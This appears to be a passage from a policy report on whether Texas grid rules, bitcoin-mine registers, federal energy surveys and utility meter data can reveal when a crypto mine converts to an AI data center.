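ERCOT has proposed to close part of this gap with PGRR144, posted in February 2026. Kang (2026) writes in *PGRR 144* that one aim is to clarify what happens when an existing computational load makes a material change. The proposal would add a fourth condition to section 9.2.1, for changes that may affect an LCL's ride-through and need further assessment. ERCOT explains in the *ROS Report* that it wants to evaluate significant modifications "even if the size of the LCL remains unchanged".

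A new section, 9.2.1.5, sets out the review:

1. The owner, or whoever proposes the change, sends ERCOT and the transmission company a dynamic model of the modified site. Test results for the new model come overlaid on the results from before the change.
2. ERCOT reviews the submission within ten business days and may take up to twenty more.
3. ERCOT then approves the change, approves it on condition of a further assessment, or rejects it. It can reject a change only if the site is subject to the ride-through rules and the model shows that it would break them.

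For a converted mine, this would create a dated comparison of the site's electrical behavior before and after the change. Large Computational Loads would also need test reports comparing the models of their power converters with real hardware. An engineer with the whole file could probably tell a hall of mining machines from a hall of AI racks.

But ERCOT would ask about electrical behavior, and an owner could answer every question without mentioning AI. ERCOT's rules treat dynamics data as protected information, so only ERCOT, the transmission companies and the owner would see the comparison. Cloud servers and AI servers might also look much the same in such a file if they used similar power equipment.

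PGRR144 is not yet in force. ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee recommended it on August 26, 2026 (ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026)), and its board did the same on September 15. In late October it was still waiting for a decision by the PUCT (ERCOT's *PGRR144* (2026)). If the PUCT approves it, the rule takes effect on the first day of the following month.

#### The objections

The mining company Hut 8 was the first to object, and in March it proposed several revisions as a compromise. ERCOT's public summary doesn't include Hut 8's reasons, but the committee that discussed the company's comments also asked how PGRR144 would differ from existing practice. ERCOT's staff replied that dynamic models were already required and that the proposal only specified what they must contain.

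The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, wanted a different test for deciding when the final data on a new site raise a problem. It also wanted to remove the requirement that ERCOT, the grid operator, approve those data before the site takes power. ERCOT replied in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) that the coalition's test would fail to identify the risk in question, and that ERCOT's review would have no clear result without the approval step.

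In *PGRR Comments*, Hubbard and Lewis (2026) wrote on behalf of Texas Industrial Energy Consumers that the group was generally not opposed to giving ERCOT more information for modeling. It strongly opposed operating requirements that ERCOT would impose directly on factories, and it asked ERCOT to limit the proposal to LCLs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a declaration of use, because the group mainly objects to ERCOT's control over operations, not to disclosure. But the group represents industrial customers, and an AI company may consider the use of its chips far more sensitive than a factory considers its voltage settings.

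### The ride-through rule and its exemption

PGRR144 is meant to support Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request 282 (NOGRR282), a rule that the PUCT approved on July 9, 2026, and that took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) on that request contains the requirements. For example, if the voltage at the grid connection drops to between 50% and 80% of normal, an LCL must ride through the dip for at least half a second. Once the voltage recovers to above 90%, the site generally has two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier draw.

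If a site fails, its owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find and report the cause, another 90 days to submit a plan, and normally 180 days to carry it out. The site isn't fined immediately, but ERCOT can order it to disconnect if its continued operation poses an imminent risk to the grid.

The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents the state's crypto industry, opposed the rule and questioned ERCOT's authority to impose it on customers. Other opponents doubted that the necessary technology was available. ERCOT kept the requirements but exempted older sites. An LCL is exempt if it was consuming power, or had written approval to energize, on or before November 14, 2025. Some unfinished sites also qualify, mainly those that had signed their agreements, funded the connection and obtained an approved study by that date. The Data Center Coalition asked unsuccessfully for a later cutoff,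 first January 1, 2027 and then June 30, 2026.

An exempt site loses its status if it makes a modification after November 14, 2025 that raises its peak demand by 75 MW or more. The rule lists no other kind of modification. On a plain reading, an owner could demolish an exempt mine, build an AI data center on the same connection and keep the exemption, because the definition of an LCL refers to the load at a site, not particular machines.

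This exemption is hard to justify on engineering grounds. The usual argument for exempting existing sites is that their owners can't easily change equipment they have already bought, but a conversion removes that equipment. The exemption also gives developers a reason to choose an old mine over a new site, and to keep any expansion below 75 MW. It isn't clear how much the exemption matters, since tenants and utilities may demand good ride-through anyway.

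### A 200 MW mine under these rules

Suppose a Texas mine has been drawing up to 200 MW from a single substation since 2022, and its owner replaces all the mining machines with AI servers between 2026 and 2028. The table shows how the current rules apply to this conversion and to three variations.

| Change at the site | New ERCOT study | Ride-through exemption | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
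| All machines replaced, peak stays at 200 MW | No | Kept | Due if the old model is invalid |
| The same, with growth to 260 MW | No | Kept | Due if the old model is invalid |
| The same, with growth to 280 MW | Yes | Lost | Due for the study |
| No growth, but a second supply from a different bus and circuit | Yes | Kept | Due for the study |

In the first case, the site remains a Large Computational Load throughout. The utility has to tell ERCOT if a Large Load exceeds the peak in its commissioning plan, but this site never exceeds it. So the only document that should change is the dynamic model, if one exists and the owner recognizes that it no longer fits the site. ERCOT's records may still list the project type as "crypto" in 2028.

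To grow to 260 MW, the owner would need more capacity from the utility, which would presumably ask what it was for. ERCOT's threshold applies to modifications of 75 MW or more, so an owner might try to expand in two steps of 60 MW. ERCOT could well treat them as one project, though.

PGRR144 would change the first row. The owner would have to submit the new model before converting the site, and ERCOT could ask for a further assessment. But ERCOT apparently couldn't reject the conversion, because the site would still be exempt from the ride-through rules.

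### What Texas asks new sites

Developers of new sites have to answer many more questions. Texas's Senate Bill 6 put the 75 MW threshold into state law in June 2025. The PUCT must write connection standards for new loads above that size. In March 2026 it voted to publish a draft with disclosure duties and substantial financial obligations for developers (Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). It has until December 2026 to finish its rules under the law (Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*).

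ERCOT already collects a set of disclosures for Batch Zero. On the attestation form that ERCOT (2026) issued for studied loads, a developer swears before a notary to the following:

- its right to use the land;
- any similar connection request in Texas that could affect this one;
- progress on site studies and permits;
- the schedule on which its peak demand will rise;
- the number, capacity and fuel of any backup generators;
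- how it plans to buy power.

The form has no field for whether a site is used for AI, cloud or mining. The entry on backup generators is an indirect clue, since AI data centers need them more than mines do. But conventional cloud data centers have generators too, so the entry could at most separate mines from AI and cloud data centers.

The developer also acknowledges a duty to report changes in the site's "load composition, technology, parameters, or development schedule" during the connection process. A company that applied as a miner and switched to AI before the site took power would probably have to report the change. Once a mine is running, the connection process is over, and its owner has only the narrower duty to replace an invalid model.

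#### The 2026 audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before any more could proceed (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. This held up 17 sites that had completed every other step by August and had a planned peak of 6,608 MW. Utility Dive reported that about 300 large data centers were involved.

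Governor Abbott asked for information on public subsidies, power supply, water, effects on neighbors and ownership, but not on the kind of computing. Ownership comes closest, because he asked for details of the "controlling interests" in each project. However, there may be several contracts between a site's owner and whoever uses the chips, as at Denton.

ERCOT's eligibility checks for Batch Zero may be more useful. Some developers have to attest that the site has an end-use customer, and ERCOT may request evidence, such as a binding contract with that customer. The contract could show that a tenant is an AI company, and it might describe the equipment. ERCOT may also inspect some sites that are due to take power soon.

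The audit covers only sites that are not yet energized, so a company would have to answer all these questions about a 200 MW AI data center on empty land but none about the same data center inside a working mine. ERCOT must file two reports by December 10, 2026, one on eligibility and one on community impact. The community impact report also uses data on medium-sized projects of 25 to 75 MW. In April, ERCOT counted 157 data centers and crypto mines of that size, totaling about 8,766 MW.

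### What federal rules would ask

Federal rules may soon include a direct question about use. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. These standards apply in Texas too, although FERC has little control over ERCOT's market. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads by December 31 and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027 (Meier 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*).

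NERC's draft defines a Computational Load Site as one that mainly contains information technology for software services, AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining or other computing at a data center. This puts AI and mining in one class, much as ERCOT does. In April NERC proposed covering sites of 20 MW or more. In August it raised the threshold to 50 MW, for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Texas RE, which oversees compliance with the standards in Texas. The revised draft would cover some mines too small for ERCOT's Large Load rules, but not Core Scientific's 20 MW site in Austin.

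NERC (2026) posted three new draft standards in August. The first, CLO-001, covers connection studies and data for grid models. Grid planners would have to collect at least three kinds of information about each site: its ride-through settings and abilities, the amount or percentage of its IT equipment, and the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment. Owners would have to update the data at least every 13 months, after commissioning if the finished site differs from the model, and after any "qualified change", which each regional planner would define.

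For converted mines, this would be a large improvement on the Texas rules. Owners would have to update the file about once a year even if the site's megawatts never changed. If they answered honestly and specifically, a conversion could go unrecorded for at most 13 months. The percentage of computing equipment would also make it easier to estimate how many AI servers a grid connection supplies.

The draft's wording would let a site comply without giving a useful answer. Because it refers to uses *or* behaviors, a planner might accept "constant load with rapid fluctuations" without learning whether the site was training a model. Riot could list both mining and AI at Rockdale without giving the megawatts for each. The duty would fall on the entity that owns and maintains the site, which in a colocation arrangement may not know what its tenant is running. A clear definition of "use" would solve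 the first two problems, but the third would require information from the tenant.

NERC scheduled the first ballot on the draft for September 9 to 18, 2026, and Meier told companies in ERCOT to prepare for implementation from 2027. The text could still change before then. A NERC working group has also been looking for ways to distinguish types of computational facilities in its models, according to Texas RE (2026). The August draft would require owners to document that their models match the settings of the equipment in service. Meier lists no equivalent check on the use an owner reports.

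## Do mining registers and energy surveys separate mining from AI?

Texas keeps a register of large bitcoin mines, separate from ERCOT's connection queue. Its legal basis is *Large Flexible Load Registration* (2023), a section of the Texas Utilities Code. Lawmakers renumbered the section from 39.360 to 39.361 in September 2025, so older documents cite the earlier number. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) adopted the detailed rule, 16 TAC 25.114, in November 2024. Its *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* contains the rule's text and the commission's replies to companies that objected to the draft.

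### Who must register in Texas

The rule defines a mine by its use, as any site that "uses electronic equipment to add virtual currency transactions to a distributed ledger". ERCOT's class of Large Computational Loads is not defined by use. The operator of a mine in the ERCOT region must register it if the site needs more than 75 MW in total and at least 10% of its peak demand is interruptible. Load is interruptible if the operator can choose to switch it off because of power prices, ERCOT's summer peaks or grid conditions.

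The commission set the 10% figure itself. The statute requires only that the load be interruptible, and the commission reasoned that very few sites can switch off completely. It also wanted to spare large sites that do a little mining and can't otherwise reduce their load. The mining company MARA Holdings argued that the commission had no authority to set such a threshold and that the law covered only sites with more than 75 MW of *interruptible* load, but the commission disagreed.

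New mines must register within one working day of first receiving retail power. Mines that were already running had until February 1, 2025. For each site, the operator reports:

- its name, address and county, and who owns the property or hosts the facility;
- its floor area and what its infrastructure looks like (permanent or movable, enclosed or open-air);
- the companies that deliver its power, its pricing zone on the grid and the identifier of the metered premises;
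- the peak load it expects in each of the next five years;
- the share of its load that is interruptible;
- its actual peak and total consumption in the previous calendar year.

The operator also gives details of the company, its parent companies and its principals, and a representative swears that the information is true and complete. There is no entry for the number of machines, their type or what any tenant computes.

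The draft also asked about backup generators, but the commission dropped that entry, partly to reduce the burden on companies. New generators would have been a clue that a mine had been converted. The description of the infrastructure may be the next best clue, because an operator that replaces a field of open containers with an enclosed hall has to update that description.

Operators must amend their registration within 30 days of any change to this information and renew it by March 1 each year. The commission puts violations in Class A, its most serious category. MARA and the power company Vistra wanted Class C, which caps penalties at $1,000 per violation per day, but the commission doubted that this would make such large companies comply. The order gives no dollar amount for Class A. A mine that fails to register can keep operating, so the penalty is the only sanction.

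Outsiders can't see the register. The commission collects the data through an internal tool, shares it with ERCOT, and has promised not to disclose competitively sensitive information unless the law requires it.

### What happens when a registered mine converts

While the rule was still a draft, Satoshi Energy asked the commission for three things: a process to determine how much of a site's load goes to mining, with regular updates; an exemption for sites where mining uses less than half of the power; and a way to deregister mines that change to another use. The commission declined all three. It said that the statute requires every qualifying mine to register and that it couldn't exempt some of them by rule.

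The order therefore covers mixed sites, but the register doesn't have to show the mix of mining and AI. The next table applies the rule to a 200 MW site at different stages of conversion. It assumes that the operator can switch off all the mining machines and none of the AI servers, and that the whole site counts as one facility.

| Mining load | AI load | Interruptible share | Must the operator register? |
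|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 0 MW | 100% | Yes |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | 50% | Yes |
| 25 MW | 175 MW | 12.5% | Yes |
| 15 MW | 185 MW | 7.5% | No |
| 0 MW | 200 MW | 0% | No |

In the third row, AI uses seven eighths of the power, but the register still lists the site as a mine. The total load is unchanged, so the interruptible share is the more useful figure. Multiplying that share by the site's peak gives a rough estimate of the mining load, here 25 MW. The commission notes that some interruptible load may be unrelated to mining. For example, an AI operator who can pause training runs when prices are high could report a large interruptible share without owning any mining machines.

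A partial conversion should also lead to an update, because the rule, read literally, requires an amendment within 30 days each time a new AI hall changes the interruptible share. MARA wanted to report only "material" changes, such as a significant expansion, but the commission refused because it found the term too vague.

The rule complicates this by not defining where one facility ends and the next begins. In the second row, the owner could register one 200 MW facility that is 50% interruptible, or treat the AI halls as a separate facility and register a 100 MW mine that is 100% interruptible. The second option would be much more informative, but the mine would no longer have to be registered if it shrank to 75 MW or less.

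A site that stops mining completely no longer meets the definition of a mine. The commission says the operator may then let the registration lapse, or perhaps give it up through an update if the online tool allows it. For example, an operator might renew in February 2026 and convert the whole site in April. The registration would expire on March 1, 2027. The commission's staff would have until December 31, 2027 to identify registrations that operators hadn't renewed, and until January 31, 2028 to send ERCOT the list. If the operator did nothing more, ERCOT's copy of the register could still list the site as a mine 21 months after it became an AI data center.

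The list of lapsed registrations would still be useful. It doesn't show why each one lapsed, and a missing mine may have closed, shrunk, become less interruptible or missed the deadline. But there can't be very many mines above 75 MW in Texas, so an investigator could check each lapsed site against satellite images or building records.

### How the US government counted mines

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, used two methods to try to count mines across the country. It published the results in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* on February 1, 2024.

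The first estimate started from the global bitcoin network. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center, estimated that bitcoin mining used between 67 and 240 terawatt-hours (TWh) worldwide in 2023. EIA assumed that the United States accounted for about 38% of this, a share that was already two years old. That gives 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity.

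For the second method, EIA's staff searched trade publications, company accounts, news articles and the web for individual mines. They also used letters that mining companies had sent to members of Congress in 2022. They found 137 mines and could estimate the maximum power use of 101 of them, which came to 10,275 MW, or about 102 MW each. EIA then assumed that mines run at 80% of capacity, an approximation based on information from a few sites. This gave about 70 TWh a year, near the top of the range from its first method.

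EIA had no records that identified mines. It could track electricity use directly at only five small power plants, in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, where miners had set up next to the generators and the plants' own consumption had risen. Elsewhere, it could find a mine only if someone had publicly identified it as one.

The count is also less useful today because EIA published it in the month that Core Scientific signed its first contract with CoreWeave, before nearly all the large conversions. The article mentions two large mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, the town where Riot now hosts AMD's servers. Using the 2024 list to rule out AI sites would probably exclude some real ones.

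### The 2024 emergency survey

To get better figures, EIA decided to survey the companies directly. On January 26, 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve federal surveys, cleared Form EIA-862 under an emergency procedure that skips the usual public comments. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), an estimated 82 companies would report every month, spending about half an hour on each report. EIA's *Supporting Statement* limited the survey to businesses that operate or lease facilities for proof-of-work mining, the kind bitcoin depends on. Responses were mandatory, and EIA could seek a civil penalty of up to $12,937 a day for each violation.

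According to The Energy Mag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024), EIA asked for each site's electricity suppliers, the number of mining machines and their age, the highest and average electric load, and the maximum and average hashrate. Hashrate is the number of hashes that the machines compute per second. With it, an analyst can estimate how much of a site's power goes to mining:

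mining load = hashrate × energy per hash

The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) gives figures for two common machines. One computes 255 terahashes (trillion hashes) per second on 5,304 watts, or 20.8 joules per terahash. The other computes 126 terahashes per second on 3,276 watts, or 26 joules per terahash. A site that reported an average load of 100 MW and a hashrate of 2.4 million terahashes per second would be using about 50 MW for mining if all its mining machines were the first type, and 62 MW if they were all the second. Cooling, losses or other computers would have to account for the remaining 38 to 50 MW. Other computers would very likely use most of it, because cooling and losses in a mine are small.

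The age of the machines would have narrowed the range further, because newer models tend to use less energy per hash. No other US form, existing or withdrawn, comes as close to measuring the share of mining at a mixed site. But the form would not have shown what the other computers were doing, and companies that had stopped mining would have dropped out of the survey.

#### The lawsuit

The survey lasted about a month. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*, the Texas Blockchain Council and a company that mines bitcoin in Texas sued EIA and OMB on February 22, 2024. They argued that no emergency justified skipping the comment period, and they called the claim that the public would otherwise suffer harm "facially absurd". EIA had pointed to the risk that growing demand from mines could strain the grid during a severe cold spell.

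A federal judge blocked the survey the next day. The judge found that the case for an emergency fell "far short of justifying such an action", and that the companies faced irreparable harm from compliance costs they couldn't recover, possible prosecution and the disclosure of proprietary information. EIA ended the emergency collection on February 26. In an agreement filed on March 1, it promised to destroy all the data it had received. It also withdrew a February 9 notice that would have extended the survey for three years, according to NCLA, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs.

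The agreement allowed EIA to propose the survey again with 60 days for comments, and Utility Dive reported that the agency intended to do so. The Congressional Research Service found that EIA had made no further attempt by April 2026, so the best federal data on mines still come from the public search of early 2024.

The judge's ruling was temporary and mainly concerned the emergency procedure, which a normal survey would avoid. The case therefore doesn't prove that the government can't ask miners such questions, though it is sometimes described that way. The finding on proprietary information is more of an obstacle, since an AI company would probably object even more strongly to reporting how many chips it has.

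### What EIA asks data centers

EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centers in March 2026, covering Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data center.

On the day the pilots began, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA in a letter for a mandatory annual report covering data centers and other large loads (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They wanted it to include hourly, annual and peak consumption, and to compare the energy used by AI servers with that used by general cloud computing, two uses that grid records combine.

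In its reply of April 9, EIA (2026) said it planned a mandatory national survey once the pilots were complete. The pilot topics it listed were annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, year of construction, floor area, cooling, PUE, server metrics and the "classification of data center types", but not AI. The types could conceivably include AI and cloud, but they could equally describe ownership, such as whether a company uses its own data center or rents out space. EIA also gave each site only some of the questions, so even a good question about what a site is used for might not have reached every converted mine.

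On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking nearly nine hours. The first survey, in 2027, would collect data for 2026. The public notice doesn't list the questions or say whether companies would have to respond. EIA would publish only aggregate figures. It is accepting comments until January 26, 2027, so the public can still request a question about what each data center is used for.

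It is also unclear whether the proposal would count a bitcoin mine as a data center. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), it covers buildings, or clearly separated parts of buildings, that house servers, storage and network equipment, as well as campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Mining machines are computers, but few people would call them servers. US statistics have also tended to separate mines from data centers. For example, the usual estimate that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 excludes cryptocurrency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

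If EIA excludes mines from the survey, a converted site would first enter it when it installs AI servers. Its first report would be a fairly clear sign of a conversion, at least to EIA staff. This would work for a mixed campus such as Rockdale only if it reported its AI halls separately. If EIA includes mines, a site could file under the same heading before and after its conversion, and only a question about use or equipment would reveal the change.

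Congress may have added a second source. According to 商傳媒, it passed an affordability and jobs act on December 1, 2026 that requires EIA to add computing loads to Form EIA-861, which utilities already use to report their annual electricity sales. Utilities could supply reliable energy figures, but they know what a site uses the power for only from what their customers have told them.

### Places that make use part of the record

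When the price of electricity depends on what it is used for, both the utility and the customer have a reason to record that use. New York's regulator allowed something similar in 2018, when it let municipal utilities introduce a separate rate for customers with high load density. The Congressional Research Service gives bitcoin mines as the example of such customers. But AI data centers also use a lot of power in a small space, so a converted mine could stay on the same rate.

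In 2019, Québec's energy regulator created a customer category for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains", and the public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a separate rate for it. Miners need approval for a specific amount of power, and Hydro-Québec charges a much higher price for mining without approval. AI falls outside the category, so the mining rate no longer applies to a mine that switches to AI. The utility's billing records should eventually show that mining has ended, but they might not identify the new use as AI, because many other businesses might pay the same rate.

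Norway has required data center operators to register with its communications authority since 2025. When ministers announced the plan, they said operators would have to disclose what digital services they provide, and they openly wanted to keep bitcoin miners out. This is the only one of these schemes in which both mining and AI could appear by name. But operators describe their own services, and "high-performance computing" would truthfully describe both an AI data center and a site that runs weather models. In June 2025 the government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers for the most power-intensive mining, which gives miners a reason to describe their services vaguely.

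The European Union collects far more data, but less about what the computing is for. Under a 2024 regulation, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report every year to a European database. They report their total energy use, the energy that reaches their IT equipment, water use, waste heat, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. They also report a type, but the types distinguish a company's own data center from one that rents out space. The separate figure for IT energy would remove much of the uncertainty about critical IT load that affects American sites. Very low data traffic might suggest mining, which exchanges little data with the outside world. Still, an operator can complete the report without mentioning bitcoin or AI, and the public sees only totals.

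| Scheme | Records mining? | Records AI? | Must the operator report a change of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas mining register | Yes | No | Only indirectly, as a lower interruptible share or a lapse |
| Form EIA-862 (withdrawn in 2024) | Yes, with hashrate | No | Monthly, as a lower hashrate |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed for 2027) | Undecided | Undecided | Once a year at most |
| Hydro-Québec's mining rate | Yes | No | In effect, because the rate depends on use |
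| Norway's data center register | If listed as a service | If listed as a service | Unclear |
| EU energy reporting | No | No | No |

The registers and surveys that sort sites into firm categories by use have one for mining, because governments wanted to limit mining or know which loads could switch off. None has a firm category for AI. A mine that converts completely therefore tends to disappear from the list of mines without appearing on a list of AI data centers, and one that converts partly may stay on the list of mines for years.

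## Can ordinary meter readings tell the uses apart?

Every large site has an electricity meter, which keeps recording after a registration has lapsed. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that about 85% of commercial meters in the United States take a reading every hour or every 15 minutes. Utilities already collect these readings, so an investigator with access to them wouldn't need new equipment.

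### What a monthly bill shows

A large customer's bill usually gives the month's energy use and peak draw. A 100 MW mine that runs at full power for four-fifths of a 720-hour month and shuts down for the rest uses 100 MW × 576 hours = 57,600 MWh, ignoring the small amount of power it draws while shut down. An AI hall that draws a steady 80 MW uses the same energy, since 80 MW × 720 hours is also 57,600 MWh. Their peaks differ, at 100 MW and 80 MW, but two other sites could produce the same pair of bills.

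| Site | Energy | Peak draw | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW mine, off for 144 hours | 57,600 MWh | 100 MW | 0.80 |
| AI campus that averages 80 MW and peaks at 100 MW | 57,600 MWh | 100 MW | 0.80 |
| AI hall at a steady 80 MW | 57,600 MWh | 80 MW | 1.00 |
| 80 MW mine that never shuts down | 57,600 MWh | 80 MW | 1.00 |

The mine that shuts down and the AI campus would get identical bills, and so would the steady AI hall and the steady mine.

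Hourly readings distinguish the two sites with a load factor of 0.80. The mine's record has 576 hours at 100 MW and 144 hours near zero, while the AI campus spends most of its time between those levels. Readings every 15 minutes are better for detecting brief drops in power use, because a mine that falls from 100 MW to 5 MW for 15 minutes still averages 76 MW over the hour. This month's hourly readings don't help distinguish the two steady sites, because both records are flat at 80 MW.

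### Load factor as a filter

A high load factor is good evidence that a site isn't an ordinary building. Parshall wanted to know whether grid data could expose small, hidden AI clusters, which run around the clock. Most businesses close at night, and their load factor is typically about 0.5. Parshall found that among 796 metered buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 6 (0.8%) had a median monthly load factor above 0.9, and 4% passed 0.9 in at least one month. The 796 buildings are a convenience sample, but a model of the whole US building stock gave lower shares.

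The sample covers buildings, not heavy industry, and smelters and chip factories also run day and night. But Parshall estimates that only about fifty US industrial sites average 150 MW or more, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steel. If an investigator found a flat load of that size anywhere else, they could be fairly confident it was computing.

Load factor is much less useful for telling one kind of computing from another. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) measured the power used by servers with NVIDIA H100 chips, then used the results to simulate a year at two data centers. One ran training and fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model), and the other ran inference. The table converts the data centers' peak-to-average ratios into load factors.

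| Average use of the servers | Training and fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The two uses differ by no more than 0.02 once the servers are at least 40% busy. How busy the servers are matters far more than the kind of work they do. The simulated training site ran many small jobs, so a site devoted to one long training run would probably be steadier.

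*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) reports a wider gap between load factors, 98.7% for training and 92.3% for inference. But each figure covers one chosen day, and a software tool generated the load profiles. Some planning studies don't separate the uses. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) acknowledges that different kinds of data center behave differently, but assumes a constant load at 90% of peak for all of them.

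### The hourly shape of each use

The best evidence on mines comes from hourly readings that ERCOT provided under a confidentiality agreement. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) uses them to analyze the combined load of large flexible sites, mostly mines, in three zones of Texas in 2021 and 2022. The sites stayed close to full capacity when electricity was cheap, but cut their load on summer afternoons by about 9% in 2021 and about 39% in 2022. Even a 39% cut for seven hours every day would lower a mine's monthly load factor only to about 0.89 if it ran at full capacity the rest of the time.

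Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, reported that from October to May the load usually varies little during the day. Larger cuts can come in the evening, when solar power fades and prices jump.

Training looks like a large, fairly constant industrial load at hourly resolution, according to Mughees and colleagues. Hourly averages hide the rapid, regular power swings that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use to distinguish training from inference in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Vercellino and colleagues simulated inference using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. This pattern faded as the servers filled up, because a hall already running at capacity can't draw more power at busy times. The simulated training site also had a daily pattern, because researchers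 submitted more jobs during the day.

Power use in real AI fleets may be steadier than a description of inference suggests. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, reconstructed the hourly power use of 155,410 chips operated by the Chinese company Alibaba over 185 days. The fleet, which did training, inference and development work, averaged about 56 MW. Its load typically varied by only about 6% within a day, partly because servers waiting for requests still draw a good deal of power. The load factor over the whole period was only 0.82, partly because the fleet grew by 39%, in steps. Li worked from the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, not from a power meter, so the exact figures depend on a model of how much power each chip uses.

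Conventional cloud computing is harder to isolate because it is rarely separated from AI in published meter data. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) used half-hourly readings from 87 British data centers. Their load was fairly stable, with a load factor above 67%. Large data centers in Texas had stronger daily and seasonal swings and a load factor above 52%. An inference site could easily fall within either range. Cloud computing and inference also serve people who are awake at the same hours, so a daily peak doesn't show which one a site is running.

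### Price response

Mining is the one use that commonly stops for economic reasons, which makes price response the most promising clue in ordinary meter data. A miner's income depends on hashprice, the expected revenue per unit of computing power per day. A machine covers its electricity cost as long as power is cheaper than this:

break-even price = hashprice ÷ energy used per day for each unit of computing power

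Majumder uses a reference hashprice of $0.15 per terahash per second per day. At that hashprice, a machine using 20.8 joules per terahash breaks even when electricity costs about $300 per MWh, and one using 26 joules breaks even at about $240. If hashprice fell to $0.05, the break-even prices would be about $100 and $80. A mine with several types of machine should therefore shut down in stages as electricity prices rise, starting with the least efficient machines.

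The Texas data are consistent with this. Majumder found that load stayed near its maximum until prices passed a threshold, then fell. A 10% rise in the electricity price reduced load by about 5% when hashprice was at its 25th percentile, by about 3% at the median, and by close to zero at the 75th percentile. A fixed price threshold would therefore be wrong for many mines. EIA assumed in a 2024 forecast that large flexible loads in Texas cut back when prices exceed $100 per MWh, but warned that actual behavior could vary greatly.

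### Avoiding the summer peaks

Texas mines have a second reason to shut down. A large user's share of transmission costs depends on its average draw during four 15-minute intervals, when demand on the whole grid peaks in each month from June through September. A user that is off during all four can avoid most of the charge for the following year. The Energy Mag's *Texas' Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) cites an estimate of about $50,000 per MW per year, or $5 million for a 100 MW mine.

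Nobody knows which interval will count as the month's peak until the month is over, so operators shut down on several hot afternoons to be safe. In early June 2026, the mining services company Luxor called for cuts in power use on two consecutive days. All four peaks in 2025 fell on weekdays at 5:00 or 5:30 p.m., so an investigator knows roughly which meter readings to check.

Shutting down at peak demand is separate from responding to power prices. The Energy Mag reports that electricity cost only about $25 per MWh at the moment of highest demand in 2025, so a site that shut down then was probably avoiding transmission charges. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) attributes most of the demand response in the ERCOT region to these charges. Factories also shut down to avoid them, so peak avoidance is a better clue at a site already known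 to contain computers.

AI operators have the same incentive but can switch off much less. Li estimates that the Alibaba fleet could have cut only about 6% of its power immediately by stopping low-priority work. A drop of 80% or 90% on a hot afternoon would be unusual for an AI hall, at least one without backup generators.

### A test for a single site

A utility could adapt Majumder's method to one customer, with at least a year of hourly readings:

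1. Estimate the site's running capacity from its highest earlier draw outside summer afternoons.
2. Mark the hours with high prices, and the afternoons on which forecasts pointed to a possible monthly peak.
3. Compare the draw in those hours with the draw at the same time on ordinary days with similar weather.
4. Note the lowest draw during each cut.

Forecasts matter in the second step because mine operators react to the peaks they expect. Butler found that they cut power use less on summer days when they didn't expect high demand, and that their behavior was inconsistent even in the peak months.

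A site's lowest draw may be the most useful reading. If a 100 MW site repeatedly falls to 5 MW, its AI servers can't have been taking more than 5 MW from the grid at those times. The lowest draw is therefore better for ruling out a large AI hall than for confirming one. A site that never cuts its load might be running AI or cloud servers, or it might be a mine with no reason to stop.

It isn't clear how often the test would be wrong. Majumder's figures are totals for whole zones, which may include some sites that aren't mines, and they are about four years old. Majumder also notes in slides from 2024 that "responses across facilities are inconsistent". Still, mining revenue was near a record low in June 2026, so most mines should be unusually sensitive to costs now. A large mine on ordinary Texas rates would have had good reason to shut down around the 2026 peaks.

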